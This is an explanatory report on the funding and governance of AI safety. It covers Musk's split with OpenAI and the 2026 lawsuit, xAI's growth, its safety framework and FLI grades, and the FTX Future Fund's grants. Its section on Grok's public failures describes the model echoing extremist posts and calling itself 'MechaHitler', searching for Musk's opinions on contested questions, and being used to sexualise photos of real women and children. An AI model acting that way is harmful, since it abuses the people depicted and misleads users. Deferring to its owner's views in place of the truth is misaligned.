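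The founders spent the next six weeks negotiating over a new for-profit company, and control was the main difficulty. Shivon Zilis, Musk's go-between with OpenAI, reported that he would not accept less than 50 to 60 per cent of the shares. He also wanted to be chief executive. Altman testified at the trial that this had made him "extremely uncomfortable", according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. By OpenAI's account, Musk said on one call that he did not care about the shares for their own sake but needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars.

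OpenAI says Musk demanded "absolute control", which is stronger than what he wrote at the time. In an email of 13 September, he proposed appointing four directors himself and giving the other three founders three seats between them. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because new investors and independent directors would join. He expected to have about a quarter of the influence on a board of 16. Two days later his wealth manager registered a company called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc.

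Sutskever and Brockman almost accepted the plan, but on 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that they had made a mistake, because it left Musk a route to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI" even if he didn't intend to use it. Musk had told them he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, though he also said he hated being one. They wrote that OpenAI existed to prevent an "AGI dictatorship", which Musk himself feared DeepMind's Demis Hassabis might create. They also had doubts about Altman, and asked why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him. They admitted that the prospect of financial returns had made them less careful about control.

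Musk replied nine minutes later. He called the email "the final straw" and said he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made a firm commitment to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool providing "free funding for you to create a startup". Altman answered that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Musk's quarterly gifts stopped, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs for a time.

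OpenAI lost most of its cash income within a day because one donor was angry. But in the same email exchange, his co-founders turned down their largest donor, and they could do so partly because other rich people were willing to step in.

### The Tesla proposal and Musk's exit

In October Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever that Musk wanted two more board seats and their commitment to the nonprofit, including promises not to leave for some time and not to recruit OpenAI's staff for another venture. OpenAI says the two considered these terms but never accepted them. In November Musk told Brockman to go ahead and look for donations, but warned that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion he needed.

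Musk did not want to fund OpenAI alone. Zilis asked how it would raise billions as a nonprofit, and Brockman wrote in his notes that Musk was "not going to give up on mars". Brockman wondered why not, if Musk really believed that AGI was coming first and would change everything. The question was reasonable, since Musk called the danger existential, but he could reply that no private fortune of the time could have kept up with Google for long.

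By OpenAI's account, Musk agreed in mid-January 2018 to a plan to raise $10 billion by selling a new cryptocurrency to the public. He had rejected it by the end of the month, writing that it would destroy OpenAI's credibility. On 31 January he told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He said that either they would fix this and he would become much more involved, or his involvement would "drop to near zero".

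In early February Musk forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" and called it "exactly right". Tesla would fund the research from its car profits. OpenAI says this would have given it a billion-dollar budget immediately, but that its staff didn't want to work at Tesla. Sutskever and Brockman had already objected the previous September to doing part of OpenAI's work through Tesla, arguing that a listed company has a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns.

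Musk left OpenAI's board on 20 February 2018. He told the staff that he would pursue advanced AI at Tesla because he thought no other organisation could get the money, and he wished them luck in finding billions of their own. He also agreed to keep donating and advising, and he paid just under $10 million more in rent before his last payment on 14 September 2020. About a quarter of his contributions to OpenAI came after he left the board.

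Musk withdrew his support from OpenAI in stages. He first withheld his main gifts, then gave up his formal role, and finally stopped paying OpenAI's rent. He still thought AI was dangerous and still wanted a counterweight to Google, but he no longer believed that OpenAI could be one.

### Whether losing Musk pushed OpenAI towards Microsoft

OpenAI moved toward commercial funding soon after Musk left, though the timing alone doesn't show that his departure was the cause. In March 2018, a few weeks after he left the board, Altman shared plans for a "new commercial venture" with Microsoft. That August, Altman sent Musk draft terms for a for-profit arm. OpenAI announced the arm, OpenAI LP, in March 2019. It capped investors' returns and formally remained under the nonprofit's control. Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion that July.

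However, it is doubtful that losing Musk caused this, because it might well have happened even if he had stayed. He had agreed to a for-profit company in the summer of 2017, while he was still funding OpenAI, and had even registered one. His regular gifts were also small compared with the sums involved.

| Amount | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| $20 million a year | Musk's quarterly gifts before he stopped them |
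| Up to $150 million | Brockman's estimate of what OpenAI needed for 2018 |
| $1 billion | Microsoft's investment, July 2019 |
| $2 billion | Microsoft's investment, March 2021 |
| $10 billion | Microsoft's investment, January 2023 |

OpenAI set up its for-profit arm because of the computing bill it expected in future, not because it was about to run out of money. In December 2018, three months before OpenAI announced the arm, Altman told Musk that it had enough money for about two years "even with aggressive growth". Brockman had written in his notes in November 2017 that more money wouldn't have made the work go faster at that moment. In January 2018 he told Musk that he had found some appetite among rich people for giving to OpenAI, but a "very large appetite" for investing in it.

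The claim is most plausible for Musk's 2015 promise. Another $870 million from him would have nearly matched Microsoft's first investment, and it might have kept OpenAI a nonprofit for a few more years. But OpenAI took another $2 billion from Microsoft less than two years after the first $1 billion. Musk wrote in December 2018 that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough and that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". If he was right, keeping his full promise would only have delayed OpenAI's move away from being a nonprofit.

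His departure probably affected control of OpenAI more than its funding. OpenAI concedes that in November 2017 the other founders privately considered removing him from the board, partly because raising capital would be easier without his demands. Brockman had written that converting the nonprofit without Musk would be wrong, and the conversion became easier after Musk resigned. So OpenAI would very likely have become a business even if he had stayed, though perhaps later and with different investors. The realistic alternatives in 2018 were a company under Musk's control or a division of Tesla.

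The argument from computing costs assumes, as Musk and OpenAI's other founders did, that they had to build AGI themselves, and before Google did. An organisation that only studied how to make AI safe could have done a great deal with $20 million a year, about twelve times what MIRI spent in 2015. Musk's money for OpenAI, though large for AI safety, was small for the race that he and his co-founders chose to enter.

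### The lawsuit and the verdict

Musk filed his federal suit in August 2024. By then, OpenAI was planning to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also serve a stated public purpose. In February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI. Botros (2025) reported that Musk wanted Altman to abandon the restructuring.

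The central legal question was whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. A restricted gift can create one, but general support does not. Musk said he had given on the condition that OpenAI would be open source and remain a nonprofit. OpenAI said his gifts were general support.

Musk had no written contract. When Judge Gonzalez Rogers asked why, his lawyer answered that Musk's relationship with Altman had been "built on trust". In March 2025 she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before a trial. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* quotes her as calling the existence of a trust "a toss-up". She also saw evidence that Musk had himself considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company.

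Judge Gonzalez Rogers's January 2026 ruling sent the main claims to trial and may matter more to other patrons than the verdict. OpenAI had argued that Musk could not sue because he had paid through intermediaries. Much of his money went through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at firms such as Fidelity and Vanguard that let donors take a tax deduction immediately and recommend grants later. Donors legally give up the money when it enters the fund. Gonzalez Rogers decided that Musk could still sue to enforce conditions on the gifts he had recommended, because otherwise many charitable trusts would be hard to enforce. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it gives donors a reason to put their conditions in writing.

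The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. According to JAM Broadcasting's *What to know about the Elon Musk v Sam Altman trial*, Musk brought two claims against OpenAI, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach. His fraud claims had survived the January ruling but were not tried. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman, undo the for-profit conversion and award up to $150 billion in damages. Los Angeles Times' *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* notes that the damages would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit arm rather than to him.

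On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The harm had to date from August 2021 or later for the trust claim, three years before the suit, and from August 2022 or later for unjust enrichment. The verdict was only advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, saying that substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

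Her January order includes that evidence. Musk testified before the trial that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled". Altman sent him the draft terms for the for-profit arm in 2018 and a draft of the announcement in 2019, and Musk didn't reply to either. In March 2019 he did ask Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in the new company. In September 2020 he wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft". Musk answered that the change happened gradually and that he could not have known its full extent until 2023.

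The Decoder (2026) reports that the jury's verdict form contains answers only about the time limits. The jury did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether OpenAI broke its terms or whether Altman and Brockman had unfairly enriched themselves. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that the jurors did not reach the question about Microsoft either. Musk was right to say that they never ruled on the merits, but his phrase "calendar technicality" understates the result, because a finding that he sued too late means that he knew, or should have known, enough to sue years earlier.

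Musk announced the same day that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, and said the result would set "a precedent to loot charities". International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), written that summer, still describes this appeal as something he had vowed to do. The appeal it reports as under way belongs to a separate case, in which Musk's company xAI accuses OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. The judge's remark about dismissing "on the spot" referred to Musk's claims, as the fuller quotation in Public TV shows. Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk* misreports it as a promise to dismiss any appeal, which a trial judge can't do when the appeal is against her own ruling.

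### Two accounts of the betrayal

Musk says he paid for a charity and his co-founders turned it into a business behind his back. The best evidence for this is in Brockman's private notes. In September 2017 Brockman asked himself, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In November, after he and Altman assured Musk's side that they supported the nonprofit, he wrote that he could not say they were committed to it, and that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". Gonzalez Rogers thought a jury could read these notes as showing an intent to deceive.

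In March 2018, Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, learned of Altman's commercial plans for OpenAI and wondered whether its big donors knew of them. He could not imagine that they had funded an open research effort so that OpenAI could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back". OpenAI later moved all its employees and nearly all its intellectual property into its for-profit arm. Altman had told Musk that investors in the arm "should never expect a profit", but the cap on their returns was above $250 billion, and there is no evidence that Altman told Musk the figure.

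OpenAI says Musk wanted a for-profit company himself, left when he couldn't control OpenAI and sued once it had succeeded without him. It also says he was trying to help its competitor xAI. Musk's court filing quoted him as insisting on a call that OpenAI remain an "essentially philanthropic endeavor". The fuller notes of that call, which OpenAI published, show him asking how to move from a nonprofit to something philanthropic that was also a "B-corp or C-corp", both kinds of company that can have shareholders. OpenAI also argues that Brockman's remark about lying concerned the specific terms Musk had set for staying a nonprofit, which Brockman and Sutskever never accepted.

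The emails also weaken Musk's case on open source. Sutskever wrote to him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk replied "Yup". At the trial, two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit arm. One of them, John Coates of Harvard, put its value to the nonprofit at around $200 billion. By that estimate, the charity ended up far richer than Musk's gifts could have made it, but its wealth doesn't show that it kept to its purpose.

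The documents don't support Musk's claim that OpenAI's turn to profit was itself the betrayal, since he proposed it and tried to lead it. He has a better case about the winter of 2017–18, when Altman and Brockman reassured him about the nonprofit more than Brockman privately thought was honest. But Musk had stopped his main gifts before most of those reassurances, so any money he gave because of them was mainly for rent, about $10 million.

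Safety played little part in any of this. The founders had called it a first-class requirement in 2015, but neither of the two conditions Musk said he attached to his gifts was about safety.

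## xAI: a safety donor founds a competing laboratory

Five years after he left OpenAI's board, Elon Musk started an AI laboratory that he controlled himself. In March 2023 he signed an open letter from FLI, to which he had once pledged $10 million, asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months. That same month, according to Fortune (2023), he and Jared Birchall, who runs his family office, incorporated a company called X.AI in Nevada. Musk announced it publicly in July as xAI.

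### From the pause letter to the launch

The letter covered systems "more powerful than GPT-4", OpenAI's best model at the time. Musk could sign it and start xAI without strictly contradicting himself, because a company with no models would need many months to reach that level. A pause would also have given a newcomer time to catch up, which is a reason to suspect his motives. But he had been warning about AI long before he started xAI. *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023) recounts that he made that remark at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2014 and asked US state governors to regulate AI in 2017.

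Musk's preparations were well under way by April. According to TIME's *What to Know About Elon Musk’s New AI Company, xAI*, he had reportedly bought roughly 10,000 graphics chips. That month he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that other companies were training their models to be "politically correct", and that he would build a "maximum truth-seeking AI" to prevent an "AI dystopia". Regret also motivated him. In May he told CNBC that he had been "a huge idiot" about leaving OpenAI before it took off.

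Musk launched xAI on 12 July with a team that included people from OpenAI, DeepMind, Microsoft and Tesla. Its safety adviser was Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that had just published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The heads of the three leading laboratories, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, had signed the statement, but Musk had not.

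When reports of Musk's plan came out in April, Hendrycks warned that a new major developer "will likely increase competitive pressures", and that companies under such pressure may sacrifice safety. In July he posted that he was "excited to help advise on AI safety" at xAI, as Dazed reported. The two statements are compatible, since someone who expects a company to exist anyway can reasonably try to make it safer. But his April warning was about a new competitor's effect on all the others, and an adviser inside xAI could do very little about that.

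### Musk's argument for a curious AI

Musk's theory was that curiosity would make xAI's systems safe. According to Silicon UK's *Elon Musk Launches AI Startup xAI*, he wanted an AI that was "maximally curious" and tried to understand the universe, rather than one with morality explicitly programmed into it. He argued that such an AI would want to preserve people because humanity is "much more interesting than not-humanity". Verdict quotes him calling this "the best thing that I can come up with from an AI safety standpoint".

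Part of the argument is sound. People who check an AI's work rely on its answers, so a system trained to give approved answers instead of true ones would be harder to supervise. But an honest system can still pursue harmful goals, and the claim about curiosity was meant to address that risk.

Jess Whittlestone, head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told TIME that it wasn't clear what "maximally curious" would mean. She called it "a huge leap" to assume that a curious AI would favour humanity. Dazed pointed out that people are curious about nature but have wiped out whole species. A biologist fascinated by beetles may kill several to study them, and doesn't need to keep every beetle alive. Similarly, an AI that found humanity interesting could keep only a small sample of it, or run experiments on people that they would never agree to.

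Whittlestone's most serious objection was that nobody can fully understand these models or predict their behaviour. Even if curiosity were a safe goal, xAI would still need a way to give a system that goal and check that it had worked. Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI had for years regarded this as the hard part of the problem, and Musk's proposal did not address it.

### How large xAI became

xAI raised $6 billion from private investors in May 2024 and another $20 billion in January 2026. It also changed its corporate form twice. It took over X, Musk's social network, on 28 March 2025, and SpaceX took over xAI on 2 February 2026, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork for its stock market listing. PYMNTS's *SpaceX Readies Expansion of Grok AI Model* (2026) puts the value of the merged company at around $1.25 trillion. SpaceX sold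 shares to the public in June and raised $75 billion, the largest such offering ever. It then renamed the AI business SpaceXAI, as the Albanian news site Mesazhi's *xAI riemërtohet në SpaceXAI me një logo të re* reports.

In 2017 Musk's co-founders at OpenAI refused a plan that could have led to his sole control of it, but he now has that control at SpaceX. His shares carry ten votes each, and SpaceX warns investors in its filing that he can decide any matter put to shareholders, including board elections. A director who wanted to delay a model on safety grounds would therefore serve only as long as Musk allowed.

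Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that AI accounted for $7.72 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending in the first quarter of 2026. This AI spending was about 200 times the $38 million Musk gave OpenAI over nearly five years. The main computing cluster, Colossus in Memphis, holds more than 200,000 graphics chips, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Records 3-Day Slide*. The revenue figure in the table comes from a later article by the same outlet, *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight*.

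| Measure | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics chips | About 10,000 (2023) | More than 200,000 in Colossus (July 2026) |
| Capital spending on AI | $12.7 billion (all of 2025) | $7.72 billion (first quarter of 2026) |
| Loss of the AI segment | $6.4 billion (all of 2025) | $2.5 billion (first quarter of 2026) |
| Revenue of the AI segment | – | $2.56 billion (second quarter of 2026) |

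xAI's models, all called Grok, have mostly followed the leaders at a short distance. Grok 4 was an exception in July 2025, when it ranked first on a widely used index of general ability, ahead of OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. xAI then fell behind and did not get back near the top until August 2026. In Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), the testing firm that compiles the index gave Grok 4.6 a score of 61, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and just behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 62 and Claude Opus 5 on 63. SpaceXAI charged at least 60 per cent less than either Anthropic or OpenAI asked for Opus 5 and Sol.

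It didn't keep that position. The website Arena ranks models by users' votes in blind comparisons. Its list for 23 to 29 November, reproduced by the Chinese technology site IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), has no Grok model in the overall top ten. Grok 4.7 entered the list for website coding in 29th place. Votes measure users' preferences rather than test performance, so the two results do not show exactly how far xAI fell behind. Musk wrote on 10 November that the coming Grok 4.8 was "not as good" as Claude Opus 5.5. He expected Grok 5 to pass it in two or three months, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival*, but gave no test results to support the forecast.

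SpaceX also sells computing power to its competitors. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for access to the Colossus data centres, in a contract that runs to May 2029, and Google agreed to pay $920 million a month.

### The risk framework and the missing reports

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, xAI joined other AI companies in promising to publish a safety framework, a document stating which dangers a company will test for and which results would stop a release. It published a draft in February 2025. The draft applied only to unspecified future models, and xAI promised a finished version within three months. It missed that deadline and published the framework on 20 August 2025.

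That version set two numerical conditions for releasing a model:

- The model must answer fewer than one in 20 of a set of forbidden questions, such as requests for help with biological or chemical weapons.
- The model must lie less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether a model under pressure will contradict what it otherwise treats as true.

Hendrycks's centre helped create MASK, so xAI's rules did draw on AI safety research. But a limit of one lie in two is very loose for a company whose safety argument rested on truth-seeking. Meeting that limit is also weak evidence against loss of control, the danger it was meant to cover, because a model could pass the test and still behave badly when acting on its own over a long task.

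xAI's record on individual models was worse at first and then improved. It released Grok 3 in February 2025 and Grok 4 on 9 July without a published safety report, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised the second omission in public. A short report on Grok 4 followed in August, about six weeks after customers had begun using the model. Later that year xAI did publish reports for Grok 4 Fast and Grok 4.1.

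### Grok's failures in public

On 8 July 2025, the day before xAI released Grok 4, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts, and apologised four days later. It blamed a change to the code around the model. For about 16 hours, it said, the change had given Grok old instructions that made it echo extremist posts by X's users. xAI said it had removed the instructions and rebuilt the system to prevent a repeat.

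Users then noticed that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Musk's own opinions before answering questions on contested subjects such as the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. xAI changed Grok's instructions again. This second fault was much less offensive but more awkward for Musk's theory, because a system that looks up its owner's opinion is not seeking the truth in any useful sense.

The next failure did more direct harm. From late December 2025, large numbers of X users used Grok to edit photographs of real women so that the women appeared in underwear or less. Some of the pictures showed children. On 9 January 2026 xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and within days X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures on the platform to show real people in revealing clothing. Musk said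 he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had produced.

SpaceX had set aside $530 million by December for possible losses in court, partly because of complaints about sexualised images, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok's 'Spicy' Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*. The company also told investors that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes, which have fewer safety filters, could bring more trouble with regulators. xAI changed the feature that had caused the scandal but kept these modes.

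### The grades from FLI

The Future of Life Institute has become one of xAI's harsher critics. In the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and gave xAI an F.

| Domain | xAI | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ | C+ |
| Current harms | F | C | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D | C+ | B- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ | D+ |
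| Governance and accountability | F | C | B |
| Information sharing | D | B- | B+ |
| Overall | F (0.65) | C (2.28) | C+ (2.66) |

xAI came seventh. It had been fourth of eight with a D in the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) covered. The fall looks steeper than it was. xAI scored 0.65, and a score of about 0.7 would have earned it a D-. FLI had also added two indicators to the domain of current harms, on safety incidents and military use, and the image scandal fell between the two editions. Nor did xAI answer FLI's questionnaire, as five of the nine companies did, so the experts had less to go on.

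In their written comments, they reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. They found no data on how well its models can do AI research, which matters because models that do it well could speed up the development of their successors. They also found no procedure linking the framework's limits to release decisions, which in their view made the limits "effectively non-binding". This is hard to reconcile with the wording of the 2025 framework, unless xAI had set conditions on paper without assigning anyone to enforce them.

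FLI campaigns for slower AI development, so it isn't a neutral judge of AI companies in general. But it has no obvious reason to be unfair to Musk, an early donor. FLI's low grades for the whole industry matter more for the comparison. No company got above a C+ overall, and OpenAI and Anthropic got only a D+ on existential safety.

### Musk's support for regulation

None of this shows that Musk stopped believing AI was dangerous. In August 2024 he said California should probably pass SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and keep the ability to shut a model down, and exposed them to lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The political arm of Hendrycks's centre co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

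His support is fairly strong evidence of sincerity, because the law would very likely have applied to xAI's next models. A cynic could answer that the law would also have burdened OpenAI, which he was suing at the time. In July 2025 xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for AI and rejected the rest, complaining that the other requirements would harm innovation. This is consistent with him accepting rules meant to prevent catastrophe while disliking most others.

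Musk was still warning about AI in 2026. At the OpenAI trial that spring, he testified that he feared a "Terminator outcome" in which AI would "kill us all", according to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Did Dario Amodei Say About Slowing Down AI Development?*. He has put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10 to 20 per cent. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. Musk shared it within an hour and wrote, "Dario is right."

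Altman and Hassabis also supported the essay, as Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* reports. Altman said OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give independent evaluators much the same access as employees. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color noted in *Elon Musk coincide con sus rivales Anthropic y OpenAI* (2026) that Musk did not expressly offer this for his own company. Within two days, Donald Trump rejected the idea of slowing down. In *Dario Is Right*, a commentary from 17 September, Grech (2026) complained that neither Musk nor Altman had yet defended the idea, and that Musk's three words of support had required no sacrifice from him.

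On 24 September, twelve days after the endorsement, a user on X suggested to Musk that Anthropic and OpenAI would have better models by the time his caught up. He replied that SpaceX would "keep accelerating" and could reach "pole position" in about six months.

Musk could defend this. A slowdown by one company that is behind would not slow the frontier, and he may favour a limit that binds everyone even as he races until there is one. His rivals hold much the same position. According to FLI's report, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all endorsed a possible pause, but only if others stop too.

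That defence does not cover outside evaluation, however, because letting outsiders examine its systems would have slowed xAI only slightly, and two competitors had already agreed to it without waiting for the rest. The same goes for a proper safety team and for safety reports published on the day of release. Musk acts on his stated beliefs when he asks for rules that bind the whole industry, but he has fallen well short of them in what xAI could do alone. He still gives the warnings he gave in 2014, so he has defected without reversing his position.

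### The field without xAI

xAI has probably made the race somewhat faster and less careful, but nobody can say by how much. Hendrycks's warning of April 2023 describes the most likely route, in which one more well-funded competitor makes the others hurry. The trouble is that the others had plenty of reasons to hurry already. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several Chinese companies would have been competing without Musk. xAI's models have also rarely been good enough to force a response, except perhaps on price.

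Without xAI, its staff and chips would also have been used elsewhere. Many of its first researchers came from OpenAI, DeepMind and Microsoft and could have continued similar work there. Some employees also left xAI for OpenAI. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that in June 2026 a judge permanently dismissed xAI's trade secrets suit against OpenAI, which concerned such former employees. Chips were scarce for much of this period, so other companies would have bought most of those that went to xAI.

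Data centres may be the exception. Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes a draft in which SpaceX said its first two Colossus II clusters cost $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of the usual industry figure. SpaceX removed the number before publishing the filing, so it deserves some caution. Anthropic now rents a good deal of Musk's company's computing power. If the number is roughly right, others would have built that capacity later or not at all, and xAI's largest effect on the frontier could be helping a competitor that FLI's experts rate as the safest of the nine. Whether that makes the world safer depends on whether Anthropic's lead is good for safety, which people in the field sharply dispute.

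xAI's effect on other companies' safety standards is just as uncertain. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened earlier promises to pause, and some of them cite what competitors might do. There is no evidence that any of the four changed its policy because of xAI. A rival with an F gives them a convenient excuse, but so do DeepSeek and Mistral.

The harm from Grok's images is much easier to attribute to xAI. Other companies' tools can also make such pictures, but xAI had put a weakly restricted image editor inside a social network it owned, where anyone could post a request under a stranger's photograph. Without xAI, that combination would probably not have existed in January 2026.

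The hardest part to estimate is how much Musk might otherwise have given. Most of xAI's billions came from investors who wanted a return and would not have given the money to charity. But Musk could have paid for safety research himself. The share offering briefly made him the first person worth a trillion dollars, and 0.01% of that is $100 million, ten times his pledge to FLI. He could have given that much and still built xAI, so founding the company does not by itself explain why he didn't.

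## FTX's money: nine months of grants and a sudden stop

Sam Bankman-Fried said he was making his fortune in order to give it away. Fortune (2022) reported that he belonged to the effective altruism movement and said it motivated his philanthropy. In 2019 he co-founded FTX, an exchange where customers could trade cryptocurrencies for ordinary money, and by mid-2022 Forbes put his wealth at $24 billion. Most of that was shares in FTX and in Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned, and digital tokens whose price depended on the two companies. FTX had lent Alameda more than half of the $16 billion in deposits that customers believed it was holding for them, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited by Williams in *FTX Collapse Imperils Philanthropic Research Funding*. Alameda used the money to cover losses and make investments, so the companies looked sound, and Bankman-Fried looked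 rich, only as long as few customers asked for their deposits back. A New York jury convicted him of fraud in November 2023.

### How the Future Fund chose its grants

The FTX Foundation, the exchange's charitable arm, opened the Future Fund at the end of February 2022 to improve "humanity's long-term prospects". At launch, the fund said it planned to give away at least $100 million that year and could in principle give away $1 billion. EA Forum's *Future Fund* lists five team members: Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Open Philanthropy; Leopold Aschenbrenner; Avital Balwit; Ketan Ramakrishnan; and William MacAskill, the Oxford philosopher who co-founded effective altruism.

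The team was too small to vet hundreds of millions of dollars in grants in the usual way, so it used its first year to test faster methods. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022) describes these methods and how well the team thought each had worked.

The open call gave anyone three weeks from 28 February to apply. The fund received more than 1,700 applications and accepted 69, or 4 per cent. A first reviewer scored each application out of ten. About a fifth scored six or more, and the fund accepted 18 per cent of those, which accounts for roughly 60 of the 69 winners. The team had hoped the call would bring in company founders from outside its own circles, and was disappointed by how few came.

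Regranting was the more unusual method. The fund gave more than 100 people, called regrantors, budgets between $100,000 and a few million dollars to give away on their own judgement. When a regrantor recommended a grant, the staff checked it for possible harm and conflicts of interest, and the fund normally approved it within 72 hours. The fund paid regrantors according to how much they gave and how good the grants seemed, and gave the most active ones more to give away. The idea was that people scattered through a field hear about promising work long before staff in a central office do.

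By mid-June the regrantors had used about $31 million of the more than $100 million set aside for them, and over half had made no grants. The team was still pleased. It thought it would not otherwise have known about most of the projects, and would probably have been happy to make about 80 per cent of the grants, by value, on its own judgement. But it was assessing its own programme after only a few months, before most of the projects had produced anything.

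The staff also made 25 grants and investments outside these programmes, using more than half of the money. The prizes they planned were still drafts in June. In September the team announced a competition with awards of up to $1.5 million for work that changed its views about AI, but FTX collapsed before the closing date.

| Method | Grants and investments | Amount | Of which AI | Amount for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
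| Regranting | 168 | $31 million | 60 | $11 million |
| Open call | 69 | $26 million | 15 | $5 million |
| Staff's own choices | 25 | $73 million | 1 | $5 million |
| Total, June 2022 | 262 | $132 million | 76 | $20 million |

(The amounts are rounded, so the columns don't add up exactly.)

The fund was less decentralised than its regranting programme suggests. Its 41 awards of $500,000 or more accounted for $109 million of the $132 million. The team had expected that other funders would have paid for the best of the staff's own choices anyway, and its experience supported this. Among the strongest projects, at least, the largest part of the spending therefore probably made the least difference.

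AI safety was an exception, because regrantors supplied over half of its money and four fifths of its grants. The largest regrant, $5 million, went to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant on top of language models. Smaller regrants included $37,500 to Thomas Kwa for AI safety research and between $3,000 and $20,000 each to more than 20 university students for summer projects, mostly on the same subject. A nine-week summer course in machine learning and safety received up to $490,000 for as many as 100 students. Through the open call, the mathematician Lionel Levine at Cornell University won $1.5 million for a group working on the theory of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

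Many of the smaller grants paid for people to enter the field. Quick decisions mattered a great deal to these people, and the fund was proud of approving a law graduate's biosecurity funding within 24 hours, in time for him to turn down a law firm. This speed also meant that people were changing careers based on promises from a donor that had existed for only a few months.

### The totals and the share for AI safety

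Reported totals for the Future Fund vary. The $132 million covers everything it had approved by June 2022, including some investments in companies, such as $1 million in a prediction market. The team expected to add about $25 million soon, which would have brought the total to about $157 million, close to the $160 million that Forbes reported for the FTX Foundation by September. The two figures probably describe mostly the same grants at different dates, though the match may be partly luck because the Foundation also gave money outside the Future Fund. EA Forum's estimate of around $100 million is too low as a total for approved grants.

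The fund did not pay every grant it approved. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023), a Reuters report, describes the $132 million as spent but also features a student whose approved grant never arrived. All of these totals are therefore best read as upper limits on what grantees received.

The June figure for AI safety was $20 million, or 15 per cent of the total. It had grown to about $30 million by the collapse, according to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter item that relays reporting by The New York Times. The same item reports that FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI organisations, but $500 million of this was an investment in Anthropic. Only the remaining $30 million or so can be compared with other donors' grants.

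Effective altruism received $34 million from the fund by June, more than AI did. Fortune (2022) pointed out that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which promotes the movement, got $13.9 million, and that Longview, a grantmaker that got $15 million, listed both MacAskill and Beckstead as advisers. This looks awkward for a fund that screened its regrantors for conflicts of interest. The movement supplied many of AI safety's staff, so some of this money would have helped the field indirectly, and the $30 million for AI may understate what the field stood to gain.

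It was still a large sum for AI safety. In four months the Future Fund approved about three times as much for AI as MIRI spent from 2010 to 2015, and at least as much as Jaan Tallinn's estimated giving to all causes in 2021.

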